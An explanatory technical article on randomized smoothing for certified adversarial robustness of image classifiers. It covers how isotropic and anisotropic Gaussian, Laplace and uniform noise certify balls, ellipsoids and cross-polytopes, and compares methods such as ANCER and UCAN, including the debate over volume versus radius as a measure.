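# Anisotropic noise and ellipsoidal certified regions in randomized smoothing

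## Randomized smoothing and the ball it certifies

Randomized smoothing is a machine learning technique that turns any classifier into a new one whose answer provably stays the same under every small enough change to the input. A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. The technique makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the original classifier on them and returns the most common class. The original form uses isotropic noise, which is equally strong in every direction, and proves that the answer stays the same within a ball around the input. Since about 2020 researchers have also worked with anisotropic noise, whose strength differs by direction, and their proofs cover ellipsoids and other stretched shapes. They disagree about what makes one of these shapes better than another.

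### Small changes that fool a classifier

Randomized smoothing defends against adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an image that a person can hardly see but that make a neural network misclassify it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) revealed this weakness in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They found the changes by maximizing the network's error, and the same change could fool a second network trained on different images. Many proposed defenses did not last, and NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes a history of inventors testing their defenses against weak attacks and stronger attacks then breaking them.

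A defense that survives every known attack may still fail against a new one. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation in a stated set, called the certified region, changes the model's answer, regardless of how an attacker finds the perturbation. Certificates of this kind are sound but not complete (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026, *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*). One can rely on a certificate that the method grants, but the lack of one does not show that the input is vulnerable.

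Three norms are commonly used to measure the size of a perturbation. Suppose an attacker brightens the first pixel of a two-pixel image by 3 units and the second by 4. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the sizes of the changes, 7. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, √(3² + 4²) = 5. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, 4. If we plot all perturbations up to a given size, with one axis per pixel, the ℓ1 norm gives a diamond, the ℓ2 norm a disk and the ℓ∞ norm a square. With more pixels, the disk becomes a ball, which is the shape of the region that Gaussian noise certifies.

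*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) illustrates the scale of ℓ2 distances between images. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of ℓ2 size 1 could change one pixel by the full 255 brightness steps, 100 pixels by 25 steps each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each. A standard input from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, has about 150,000 such values.

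### From noise to a radius

Randomized smoothing builds a smoothed classifier g from a base classifier f, which may be any network. It adds Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise with standard deviation σ to an input x, independently for each pixel, and runs f on the result. f may classify some noisy copies as "panda" and others as "gibbon". g returns the class that f gives with the highest probability under this noise. Cohen and colleagues use the same σ for every input.

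Write p_A for the probability of the top class and p_B for that of the runner-up. Their theorem is that g returns the same class at x + δ for every perturbation δ whose ℓ2 length is below

σ·r, where r = ½ (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.999) is about 3.09. The quantity r is the gap between the top class and the runner-up on that scale. Two earlier groups had proved guarantees for the same noise, but with smaller radii.

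The proof is easiest to follow with two classes, where p_B = 1 − p_A and the gap is simply Φ⁻¹(p_A). When an attacker moves the input by δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by δ with it. We know how often f returned the top class before the move, and nothing else about f. So we look for the worst case: of all classifiers that return the top class with probability p_A at x, which one loses most of that probability when the cloud moves? The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on statistical tests, supplies the answer. It is a classifier that cuts the space in two with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For this classifier the probability of the top class after the move is

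Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 length of the perturbation. That stays above one half exactly as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A), and no actual network can do worse.

For example, with σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the gap is 1.28 and the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. A perturbation of length 0.5 could at worst reduce the top class's share of the noisy copies from 90% to 61%, which is still a majority. The guarantee ends at length 0.64, where the worst case is an even split.

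The certified region is a ball because isotropic noise is the same in every direction, so the formula depends only on the length of δ. Cohen and colleagues also proved that this ball is the largest region that can be certified from p_A and p_B alone. For any perturbation longer than the radius, some base classifier has those same probabilities but produces a smoothed classifier whose prediction changes.

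The actual network may be far more robust than this worst case. In one of their examples, the input is a single number and f returns the wrong class only in a narrow interval. The interval is so narrow that the wrong class never gets a majority under noise, so g returns the right class for every input, and no perturbation of any size can change its answer. But at the middle of the interval the right class may have only a slim majority, in which case the certified radius is close to zero.

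### Estimating the probability

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They first run 100 noisy copies of the input through f and pick the most frequent class. They then run 100,000 fresh copies and count how often f returns that class. From the count they compute a lower bound on p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence. For the runner-up's probability they use one minus that bound, as if all the remaining probability belonged to a single class. If the lower bound is above one half, the procedure returns the class and a radius; otherwise it abstains.

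In the example above, 90,000 hits out of 100,000 would give a lower bound of about 0.897 and a radius of 0.63 instead of 0.64, so sampling reduces the radius only slightly. The reduction is larger when the top class's probability is close to 1. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the bound stays just below 1, and *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) puts the resulting maximum radius at about 3.8σ. The shortcut for the runner-up also reduces the radius when several classes share the probability. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) compares the two versions of the radius. If the top class has probability 0.45 and the runner-up 0.20, the shortcut certifies nothing because 0.45 is below one half, while the full formula with σ = 0.5 gives a radius of 0.18.

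This sampling is slow. Certifying one ImageNet picture took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on a 2018 graphics card, and *RRISE* (2026) puts the time for 50,000 pictures at more than 1,500 GPU-hours. Zargarbashi and colleagues cut the certification step to a single run of the network, but their guarantee is weaker because it limits the rate of wrong approvals only on average over many inputs, not for any particular one.

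### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee covers only g, so an attacker may still fool the base classifier f with an invisible change to a certified input. Predicting with g also requires sampling, though far less than certification does. With 100 noisy copies per ImageNet picture, Cohen and colleagues' procedure took 0.15 seconds per prediction but abstained on 12% of pictures. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius can cause more abstentions by pushing the top two classes close to a tie, even though g's answer does not change.

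The guarantee is also statistical, because each run of the certification procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius within which g is not stable. It covers only stability, so g can misclassify an image and provably return the same wrong label throughout the ball.

A deployed system receives only one version of an input, which may already have been altered. The ball is convenient here because distance is symmetric. If the altered image is within distance 0.5 of the clean one, a certificate of radius 0.5 or more around the altered image also covers the clean one.

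### How much noise to add

The radius is σ times r, but r shrinks as σ grows, because more noise hides more of the picture and f makes more mistakes. Raising σ can therefore increase or decrease the radius. Suppose we double σ from 0.5 to 1 in the example. If p_A falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the radius grows from 0.64 to 0.84, but if p_A falls to 0.7, the radius drops to 0.52. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) shows that, for idealized class regions, the certified radius rises with σ and then falls to zero, which it reaches at a smaller σ when the region is narrow.

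A network trained only on clean images tends to do badly on noisy ones. To reduce this loss of accuracy, Cohen and colleagues trained each base classifier on images with added noise of the same σ used for smoothing. According to *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), smoothing in practice still needs a base classifier trained in some such way to give useful certificates.

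Results are usually reported as certified accuracy at a given radius, which is the share of test inputs that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least that size. Cohen and colleagues reported these figures, in percent, for CIFAR-10, a set of small color pictures in ten classes.

| σ | radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
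| 0.25 | 77 | 61 | 42 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 66 | 55 | 43 | 32 | 22 | 8 |
| 1.00 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 28 | 22 | 14 |

The radius 0 column shows plain accuracy, which falls by almost half from the top row to the bottom. The zeros appear because the number of samples limits the radius that can be certified. With σ = 0.25, that limit is about 0.95. On ImageNet, the best certified accuracy was 49% at radius 0.5 (with σ = 0.25) and 12% at radius 3 (with σ = 1).

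Many papers summarize such a table with the average certified radius, which is the mean of the certified radii over the test set, with a wrong answer counting as zero. It equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. *MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020) trained networks to enlarge the certified radius directly and reported gains on this average. Sun and colleagues make a good case that the field should drop it. Φ⁻¹ climbs steeply near 1, so raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image adds about 0.7σ to its radius, while raising p_A on a hard image adds nothing if it stays below one half.

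In a toy example from Sun and colleagues, the test set has two equally common classes and σ = 1. A useless classifier that always returns the first class is right on half the images, each with the maximum certified radius of 3.8, so its average radius is 1.9. A classifier that returns the correct class with probability 0.9 on every image averages less than 1.3. On real data, they found that the training methods with the best averages did worse on hard images than plain training with noise.

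### Where the ball stops

A ball has the same radius in every direction, so its radius is limited by the distance to the nearest decision boundary, where the classifier's answer changes. Suppose the boundary is 0.3 away to the left and right of an input and 3 away above and below it. The largest safe disk has radius 0.3. An ellipse that reaches 0.3 sideways and 3 up and down is also safe and has ten times the area.

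Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *ANCER* with a classifier they trained on a two-dimensional toy dataset, where the two classes differ by their distance from the origin. They compare the best circle with the best ellipse at two inputs. At one, the boundary curves so that the best ellipse is almost round and gains nothing over the circle. At the other, the circle stops at the closest part of the boundary, while the ellipse extends well past that distance in directions where the prediction stays the same. They found the same contrast around a single CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 dimensions. In the two directions where the classifier's score curves most sharply, the ball was close to the best possible shape. When they paired the most sharply curved direction with the flattest one, the ball missed much of the region where the prediction stays the same.

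Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* that lying inside the ball is sufficient but not necessary for a perturbation to be harmless. Cohen and colleagues proved that, with isotropic noise, p_A and p_B alone cannot certify anything beyond the ball. Certifying a region that extends farther in some directions from these two numbers alone therefore requires noise of a different shape.

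## How shaped noise certifies an ellipsoid

If we add Gaussian noise to a two-pixel image, with standard deviation 0.25 on the first pixel and 1 on the second, the certified region is an ellipse four times as long in the second pixel's direction as in the first's. We still define the smoothed classifier g and estimate p_A and p_B by sampling as before.

In general, a covariance matrix Σ sets the shape of the noise. If the noise in each pixel is independent, Σ is diagonal and lists the variances, which are the squares of the standard deviations. A full matrix also has entries off the diagonal. These make the noise in one pixel rise or fall together with the noise in another, so the cloud of noisy copies can stretch in a slanted direction. The theorem is that g returns the same class at x + δ for every perturbation δ with

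√(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) ≤ r, where r = ½ (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

With a diagonal Σ, the left side is √((δ₁/σ₁)² + … + (δₙ/σₙ)²). We divide the change in each pixel by that pixel's standard deviation and then take the straight-line length of the result. Statisticians call this the Mahalanobis distance, and *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) uses it for a certificate whose Σ comes from the data near each input. If every pixel has the same standard deviation σ, the condition reduces to ‖δ‖ ≤ σr, which is the ball.

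Suppose p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1 in the two-pixel example, so r = 1.28. A perturbation of 0.2 in the first pixel and 0.9 in the second is 0.8 and 0.9 when each change is divided by its pixel's noise standard deviation. Its stretched length is √(0.64 + 0.81) = 1.20, which is less than r, so the certificate covers it. If we swap the two changes, the ℓ2 length is still 0.92, but the stretched length is 3.6, far outside the ellipse.

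The theorem first appeared in 2020, in the appendices of two papers on image transformations. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, studied attackers who rotate or shift an image. Their classifier rotates the image by random angles instead of adding noise to its pixels, so the certificate covers a range of angles. In the appendix they proved the ellipsoid bound for any positive definite Σ, that is, any Σ that puts some noise in every direction, but they used only equal variances in the main text. The proof covers every transformation whose amounts add up when it is applied twice, including adding a perturbation to the pixels. Li, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, proved the diagonal case. They needed unequal variances for attackers who change brightness and contrast together, because the two quantities have different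 units.

### Proof by a change of units

The shortest proof turns shaped noise into isotropic noise. Hong and colleagues, who call their method UCAN, use this route.

Let Σ^½ be the matrix whose square is Σ. For a diagonal Σ it simply lists the standard deviations. If ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 in every direction, then Σ^½ε is Gaussian noise with covariance Σ. Now express the image in units of noise, so that an input x becomes z = Σ^(−½)x. In the example, this multiplies the first pixel by 4 and leaves the second as it is. Define a new base classifier f′ that converts its input back to ordinary pixel values and then runs f:

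f′(z) = f(Σ^½z).

If we add the isotropic noise ε to z, f′ runs f on x + Σ^½ε. So f′ under isotropic noise returns each class with the same probability as f under the shaped noise, and p_A, p_B and r are the same for both.

The ball certificate of Cohen and colleagues holds for any base classifier, including f′. With a standard deviation of 1, it guarantees the same answer for every change u in the new units with ‖u‖ ≤ r. In ordinary pixel values, that change is δ = Σ^½u. Since u = Σ^(−½)δ, the condition ‖u‖ ≤ r becomes √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) ≤ r, which defines an ellipsoid in pixel values.

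Every step of this argument is exact. The ball is the largest region that can be certified from p_A and p_B alone, and because every f corresponds to exactly one f′, the same is true of the ellipsoid. For any δ outside the ellipsoid, some base classifier has the same two probabilities, but δ changes the prediction of its smoothed classifier.

### Proof by a bound on the slope

Eiras and colleagues derive the same ellipsoid by bounding how fast the smoothed score can change. In their version, f gives each class a score between 0 and 1, and g averages those scores over the noise.

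A function is L-Lipschitz if it changes by at most L per unit of distance. If every class's score is L-Lipschitz and an attacker moves the input by a distance ‖δ‖, the top class's score falls by at most L‖δ‖ and the runner-up's rises by at most L‖δ‖. The top class stays ahead as long as ‖δ‖ is less than the difference between the two original scores, divided by 2L. This holds for any way of measuring distance, including the stretched norm √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ). A useful value of L is hard to find for an ordinary network, but averaging over noise smooths the scores, and one can then calculate L exactly.

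Eiras and colleagues bound Φ⁻¹ of the average score, and they prove that this quantity changes by at most 1 per unit of the stretched norm. The average score itself can change quickly near 0.5 but only slowly near 1, so bounding it with a single L for the whole range would be too pessimistic for confident predictions.

To see why, take a direction u of length 1 in units of noise. The slope of the average score in that direction equals the average, over all noisy copies, of f's score multiplied by how far the copy lies along u. Among all f with average score p, the slope is largest for one that gives its full score to the copies farthest along u and zero to the rest. This f divides the space with a flat boundary, like the worst case in the proof of the ball certificate. Its slope is φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), where φ is the height of the standard bell curve.

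The slope of Φ⁻¹ is exactly the reciprocal of this amount. At p = 0.9, for example, the average score can change by at most 0.175 per unit, and Φ⁻¹ has a slope of 5.70. At p = 0.5, the two numbers are 0.399 and 2.51. Their product is 1 at every p. With L = 1, the general rule gives half the difference between Φ⁻¹(p_A) and Φ⁻¹(p_B), which is r.

Neither proof requires a diagonal matrix. Eiras and colleagues state that their results hold for any positive definite Σ, and they use diagonal matrices only for efficiency. Storing a full matrix for one ImageNet image takes about 23 billion entries, while a diagonal one takes about 150,000.

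### Neither proof is tighter

For Gaussian noise, the slope argument and Hong and colleagues' change of units certify the same ellipsoid for a given Σ, p_A and p_B, because both proofs end in the same inequality with the same r. That ellipsoid is the largest possible, so Hong and colleagues are wrong to write that, in this case, their method gives "tighter certificates (no gradient over-approximation)". The slope bound cannot be tightened, because for a base classifier with a flat boundary, Φ⁻¹ of the smoothed score changes by exactly 1 per unit in the direction that crosses the boundary.

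Hong and Hong, who also co-wrote UCAN, had made the same point in an earlier paper, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing* (2022). They describe their theoretical results as the same as those of Eiras and colleagues, reached in a different way.

The worry about slopes does apply to cruder bounds. Eiras and colleagues also give a certificate for a mixture of several Gaussians, and it bounds the average score directly. It certifies a stretched length equal to the difference between the two scores divided by √(2π), which can never exceed 0.40. For a single Gaussian with scores of 0.9 and 0.1, it gives 0.32, while the certificate that uses Φ⁻¹ gives 1.28. Leaving out Φ⁻¹ explains only the smaller part of that loss. The average score changes by at most 0.399 per unit, and bounding it directly with L = 0.399 would still give 1.00. The rest of the loss comes from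 the mixture certificate's L of 1.25, which is about three times as large as necessary.

As further support, Hong and colleagues cite their experiments, in which UCAN certified 75% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 1.25, against 31% for ANCER, the method of Eiras and colleagues. Because the two proofs give the same formula, the difference has to come from the choice of noise, the training of the network, or the way each method treats noise that varies from input to input. Both proofs assume that the noise has the same Σ around x and x + δ, so they do not cover a classifier that would choose a different Σ for the altered image.

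The change of units also works for other kinds of noise without a new calculation, whereas the slope argument needs a new L for each kind.

### The size of the ellipsoid

For a diagonal Σ, the ellipsoid's semi-axes lie along the pixel axes and have lengths rσ₁, …, rσₙ. For a full Σ, they lie along the eigenvectors of Σ, the directions in which the noise is uncorrelated, and each has length r times the standard deviation of the noise in that direction.

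| | Diagonal Σ | Full Σ |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Vₙ · rⁿ · σ₁σ₂…σₙ | Vₙ · rⁿ · √det Σ |
| Proxy radius | r · (σ₁σ₂…σₙ)^(1/n) | r · (det Σ)^(1/(2n)) |
| Certified radius | r · smallest σᵢ | r · √(smallest eigenvalue of Σ) |

Here Vₙ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, which is π for n = 2, and det Σ is the determinant of Σ, the product of its eigenvalues. The proxy radius is the radius of a ball with the same volume as the certified region. Hong and colleagues call it ALM and note that the two are equivalent. The proxy radius is never smaller than the certified radius, and it equals the certified radius only when the region is a ball.

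In the two-pixel example, the proxy radius is twice the certified radius. With standard deviations of 0.25 and 1 and r = 1.28, the certified ellipse has semi-axes of 0.32 and 1.28, so its area is 1.29 and its proxy radius is 0.64. Its certified radius is the shorter semi-axis, 0.32. Isotropic noise with σ = 0.5 and the same r would certify a disk of the same area, with a radius of 0.64 in every direction.

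An ellipsoid contains a ball around the same input if the ball's radius is at most the shortest semi-axis. So when a paper reports an ℓ2 radius for shaped noise, that radius depends only on r and the smallest standard deviation. Hong and Hong state their main theorem in this form, with a radius equal to the product of the two. They add that more noise in the other directions does not affect the radius, which is true only if r stays the same. Stronger noise in any direction can make f err more often, which lowers p_A and therefore r, and r scales every semi-axis.

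If a direction receives no noise, the ellipsoid's semi-axis in that direction is zero, and the proofs fail because Σ has no inverse. Hong and colleagues suggest adding a small amount to the diagonal of Σ. The proofs then hold, but the ellipsoid is very thin in that direction and the certified radius is correspondingly small.

### Other noises and norms

Nothing in the change of units depends on the noise being Gaussian or on the ℓ2 norm. Hong and colleagues state the general rule as follows. Suppose someone has already proved that isotropic noise ε guarantees the answer for all δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ R, where ‖·‖ₚ is the ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm and R depends on the class probabilities. Then for any invertible matrix A, the noise Aε guarantees it for all δ with

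‖A⁻¹δ‖ₚ ≤ R,

where R now uses the probabilities under the new noise. The proof is the one above, with A in place of Σ^½. The rule also applies to methods that compute R numerically and have no formula for it. One trap for readers of the paper is that it writes Σ for A and calls it the covariance matrix. For Gaussian noise with standard deviations of 1 and 10, A has 1 and 10 on its diagonal, while the covariance matrix has 1 and 100.

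The noise can also include a fixed offset μ, which shifts all the noisy copies of an input by the same amount. The offset does not appear in the bound, since it shifts the copies of x and x + δ equally. It can still help, because f may be more accurate on the shifted copies. Hong and Hong use it to move noisy copies of an image toward the center of its class.

Hong and colleagues collected the following results, which all use noise stretched in this way. The formulas are for two classes, and λ is the scale of the noise before stretching. The numbers are for p_A = 0.9, λ = 1 and the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. Noise strength at the same λ can differ between rows, so the numbers can't be used to rank the noises.

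| Noise | Norm | R | Example | Stretched region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | ℓ2 | λΦ⁻¹(p_A) | 1.28 | ellipsoid |
| Laplace | ℓ1 | −λ ln(2(1 − p_A)) | 1.61 | cross-polytope |
| Uniform | ℓ1 | 2λ(p_A − ½) | 0.80 | cross-polytope |
| Gaussian | ℓ∞ | λΦ⁻¹(p_A)/√d | 0.023 | box |
| Uniform | ℓ∞ | 2λ(1 − (3/2 − p_A)^(1/d)) | 0.0003 | box |

Here d is the number of dimensions. Laplace noise has a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian noise. The box for Gaussian noise is the part of the ellipsoid that is convenient to describe in the ℓ∞ norm. Its corners lie on the ellipsoid's surface, so it adds no points to the certified region.

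A cross-polytope is the shape that the ℓ1 norm gives in any number of dimensions: a diamond in two and an octahedron in three. Eiras and colleagues derive the stretched version for uniform noise with their slope argument. They add to pixel i a random value between −λᵢ and λᵢ, so the noisy copies fill a box around the input. The answer then stays the same for every δ with

|δ₁|/λ₁ + … + |δₙ|/λₙ ≤ g_A − g_B,

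where g_A and g_B are the average scores of the top class and the runner-up.

This bound is easy to see for a change in one pixel. When the box moves by δ₁ along the first axis, it leaves a fraction |δ₁|/(2λ₁) of the volume it covered. In the worst case, f returns the top class everywhere in the part the box leaves and the runner-up everywhere in the part it enters. The top class then loses that fraction and the runner-up gains it, so the difference between them shrinks by |δ₁|/λ₁. For changes in several pixels, we can add up these reductions.

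With half-widths of 0.25 and 1 and scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the region is a diamond that reaches 0.2 along the first axis and 0.8 along the second. Its area is 0.32. In n dimensions, the volume is (2R)ⁿ/n! times the product of the half-widths, where R = g_A − g_B is the difference between the scores. The largest regular ℓ1 ball inside the region has a radius of R times the smallest half-width. Since R cannot exceed 1, the region never extends past the noise's half-width along any axis. Gaussian noise has no such limit in theory, but sampling imposes one in practice.

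Adding up the losses along each axis counts some of the volume twice, so the sum overstates how much of the box a diagonal shift loses. For uniform noise of equal width, Li and colleagues use the exact overlap, which requires the product of the factors 1 − |δᵢ|/(2λ) to stay above 1 − (p_A − p_B)/2. This condition agrees with the cross-polytope when only one pixel changes. For equal changes in two pixels, with λ = 1 and the same scores, the exact condition allows up to 0.45 in each pixel and the cross-polytope allows 0.40. If the attacker spreads the change evenly over thousands of pixels, the exact region extends about 28% farther than the cross-polytope. Rescaling each axis extends the exact condition to unequal widths, with λᵢ in place of λ.

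So for uniform noise, the slope argument misses part of the certifiable region. But UCAN's certificate misses the same part, because it stretches the ℓ1 result that gives the cross-polytope.

### A straight boundary in two dimensions

A two-class linear classifier shows how the shape of the noise can both help and hurt certification. Suppose the input lies at distance 1 from the decision boundary, and let w be the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary.

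A noisy copy changes class only if the noise moves it more than 1 toward the boundary. Only the part of the noise along w matters, and its standard deviation is s = √(wᵀΣw). Therefore p_A = Φ(1/s) and r = 1/s. The ellipsoid's farthest reach in direction w is rs = 1, so the ellipsoid touches the boundary whatever Σ we choose. Doubling the noise's standard deviation in every direction halves r and leaves every semi-axis the same length, so the region depends only on the proportions and orientation of the noise.

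Suppose the boundary is perpendicular to the first axis and 1 away. With isotropic noise, the region is a disk of radius 1 and area π. Now suppose the noise has standard deviation 1 along the first axis and 10 along the second. Noise along the second axis is parallel to the boundary, so it never changes f's output. Therefore s = 1, r = 1 and p_A = 0.84, the same as for isotropic noise with σ = 1. The semi-axes are 1 and 10, and the area is 10π. The shortest semi-axis is still 1, and no noise could make it longer, because the boundary is 1 away. But the area has no upper limit, and a standard deviation of 1,000 along the second axis would give 1,000π.

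If the boundary tilts but the noise stays the same, some of the strong noise points across the boundary, so p_A falls and both semi-axes shrink.

| Tilt of the boundary | p_A | Semi-axes | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.84 | 1 and 10 | 10π |
| 10° | 0.69 | 0.50 and 5.0 | 2.5π |
| 17.5° | 0.62 | 0.32 and 3.2 | π |
| 45° | 0.56 | 0.14 and 1.4 | 0.2π |

A tilt of 10° removes three quarters of the ellipse's area and half of its certified radius. At 17.5° the ellipse has no more area than the disk, but its certified radius is less than a third of the disk's. When the boundary is diagonal, the ellipse has a fifth of the disk's area and a seventh of its certified radius.

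No other choice of two standard deviations helps against the diagonal boundary. The area is π·σ₁σ₂ divided by the average of σ₁² and σ₂², which is largest when σ₁ and σ₂ are equal and the region is the disk. A larger area requires rotating the noise to align with the boundary. With a standard deviation of 1 across the boundary and 10 along it, the semi-axes are again 1 and 10 and the area is again 10π.

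This rotated noise has a variance of 50.5 in each pixel and a covariance of −49.5 between them, so when one pixel gets brighter the other nearly always gets darker. If we kept the variances and dropped the covariance, the noise would be isotropic with a standard deviation of 7.1, and the certified region would be a disk again. The whole gain comes from the correlation between the pixels, which a diagonal covariance matrix cannot express.

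A real network's boundaries curve and run in different directions around different inputs, so noise that suits one image may be badly wrong for the next. Eiras and colleagues warn that a fixed anisotropic shape could do much worse than isotropic noise. As an example, they take the elongated ellipse that fits one input of their toy dataset and apply it to the other input, where the best shape is almost round.

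## The case for volume, with noise fitted to each input

ANCER, a method by Eiras and colleagues, fits a separate ellipsoid to each input instead of using one fixed shape. It searches for the ellipsoid with the largest volume, because Eiras and colleagues consider a larger certified region worth having even if its shortest semi-axis stays the same. They released the method in 2021 and published it in a journal in 2022.

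### What a radius leaves out

Suppose two networks classify the same CIFAR-10 image correctly. The first network's answer changes at a distance of 0.1 in every direction. The second network's answer changes at 0.1 along one of the 3,072 axes and at 2 along all the others. The largest safe ball has radius 0.1 in both cases, so comparing radii does not distinguish a prediction that is fragile in every direction from one that is fragile along a single axis. An ellipsoid around the second network's input could have one semi-axis of 0.1 and 3,071 semi-axes of 2. Its proxy radius, the radius of a ball with the same volume, would be 1.998.

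Eiras and colleagues sketch a similar case, in which a thin region of another class extends toward an input that is otherwise surrounded by safe space. They accept that balls are useful for reasoning about the worst case, but object that a ball shows only how close the nearest danger is, not where else the classifier is safe. They also cite earlier work which found that often only a few directions lead to a wrong answer within a fairly small distance of an image. If that is typical, most of the safe space around an image lies outside its ball.

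An ellipsoid also shows which changes are harmless. In the CIFAR-10 examples that Eiras and colleagues display, ANCER generally put the strongest noise on background pixels, so the certified region extends farthest there. Eiras and colleagues also show altered images that look the same as the originals and lie outside the best ball but inside the ellipsoid. These few pictures illustrate the argument but don't show how common such cases are.

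### Two ways to compare regions

A larger region is clearly better only if it covers every perturbation the smaller one does, so Eiras and colleagues start with a superset test. Under this test, one certificate is superior to another if both assign the input the same class and the first region strictly contains the second. This is the best argument for their approach because it requires no assumption about which perturbations an attacker prefers.

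An ellipsoid contains a ball centered on the same input if its shortest semi-axis is at least as long as the ball's radius. For example, an ellipse with semi-axes of 0.64 and 2 contains a disk of radius 0.64. An ellipse with semi-axes of 0.5 and 10 has a far larger area than the disk but does not contain it. Neither region contains the other, so containment cannot rank them.

Volume can be used to rank any two regions and to measure how much larger one is. But raw volumes are unwieldy in high dimensions. For a CIFAR-10 image, lengthening every semi-axis by 1% multiplies the volume by about 19 trillion, while the proxy radius rises by only 1%. Eiras and colleagues use the proxy radius to plot balls and ellipsoids on the same chart. Certified accuracy at a proxy radius of 1 is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier classifies correctly with a certified region at least as large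 in volume as a ball of radius 1.

Shortening a single axis barely changes the proxy radius. Halving one of 3,072 equal semi-axes halves the certified radius but lowers the proxy radius by only 0.02%. ANCER therefore combines the two criteria in its stated goal, which is to find the ellipsoid with the largest proxy radius among those that contain the best ball for an input.

### One average shape for all images

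Eiras and colleagues tested their warning about fixed shapes on a CIFAR-10 network trained with SmoothAdv, a method that trains on images altered to fool the smoothed classifier. They fitted noise to each test image, then used the average of the fitted noise for every image. With this shared noise, the average certified radius was 0.329, compared with 0.565 for isotropic noise and 0.871 for noise fitted to each image. Even the average proxy radius of the shared noise, 0.379, was smaller than the average radius for isotropic noise.

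The experiment supports fitting noise to each image, but it does not isolate the effect of shape. When all images share the same noise, the ratio of the average proxy radius to the average certified radius depends only on the noise's shape. That ratio was 1.15, so the typical standard deviation was about 15% above the smallest one, and the noise was close to isotropic. Plain accuracy also fell from 45% to 29%, so the averaged noise was probably too strong for many images, whatever its shape.

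### The best ball for each input

ANCER starts from a ball whose σ is already chosen separately for each image. Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020) argued in *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* that no single σ suits every image. An image far from any decision boundary could tolerate more noise and get a larger radius, while the same noise might push an image near a boundary into the wrong class.

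Doubling σ from 0.5 to 1, for instance, could raise one image's radius from 0.64 to 0.84 and lower another's from 0.64 to 0.52, so any single σ would give at least one of them a smaller radius than it could get with a different σ.

Alfarra and colleagues choose σ for each input by maximizing the radius σ·r, where r also depends on σ. They use gradient ascent, repeatedly estimating how the radius changes with σ and moving σ a small step in the direction that increases it. Because the noise depends on σ, this estimate would otherwise be very erratic, so they write each noise sample as σ times a standard noise sample, which lets them differentiate the network's output with respect to σ. In most of their experiments, one noisy copy of the input per step was enough.

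Compared with the usual settings, the method lowered σ from 0.5 to 0.368 for one image and raised it from 0.25 to 0.423 for another. On CIFAR-10 networks trained with Cohen and colleagues' method, choosing σ per image raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 40.1% to 47.8%. Choosing σ per image during training as well raised it to 50.4%. The corresponding ImageNet figures were 49.0%, 53.6% and 58.4%.

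### From the ball to an ellipsoid

Eiras and colleagues found their stated goal hard to optimize directly, because it requires the ellipsoid to contain the best ball at every step. They replaced that requirement with a reward for a long shortest axis. ANCER maximizes

r · (σ₁σ₂…σₙ)^(1/n) + κ · r · (smallest σᵢ),

where the first term is the proxy radius, the second is the certified radius times a weight κ, and r changes with the noise. The procedure for one input is as follows.

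1. Find the best isotropic σ with the method of Alfarra and colleagues, and give every pixel that standard deviation.
2. Draw 100 samples of standard noise, multiply each pixel's noise by that pixel's standard deviation, and add the results to the input.
3. Run the network on the 100 noisy copies, average its scores for each class, and compute r from the two highest averages.
4. Use the gradient of the objective to adjust all the standard deviations at once, with a standard optimizer called Adam.
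5. Raise any standard deviation that has fallen below its starting value back to that value.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there have been 100 rounds, then certify the input with the final noise.

The procedure adjusts 3,072 numbers for a CIFAR-10 image and about 150,000 for an ImageNet image. The code caps the averaged scores at 0.999 when it computes r. Once the network is that confident, raising the top score further no longer widens the estimated gap, and ANCER gains mainly by adding noise.

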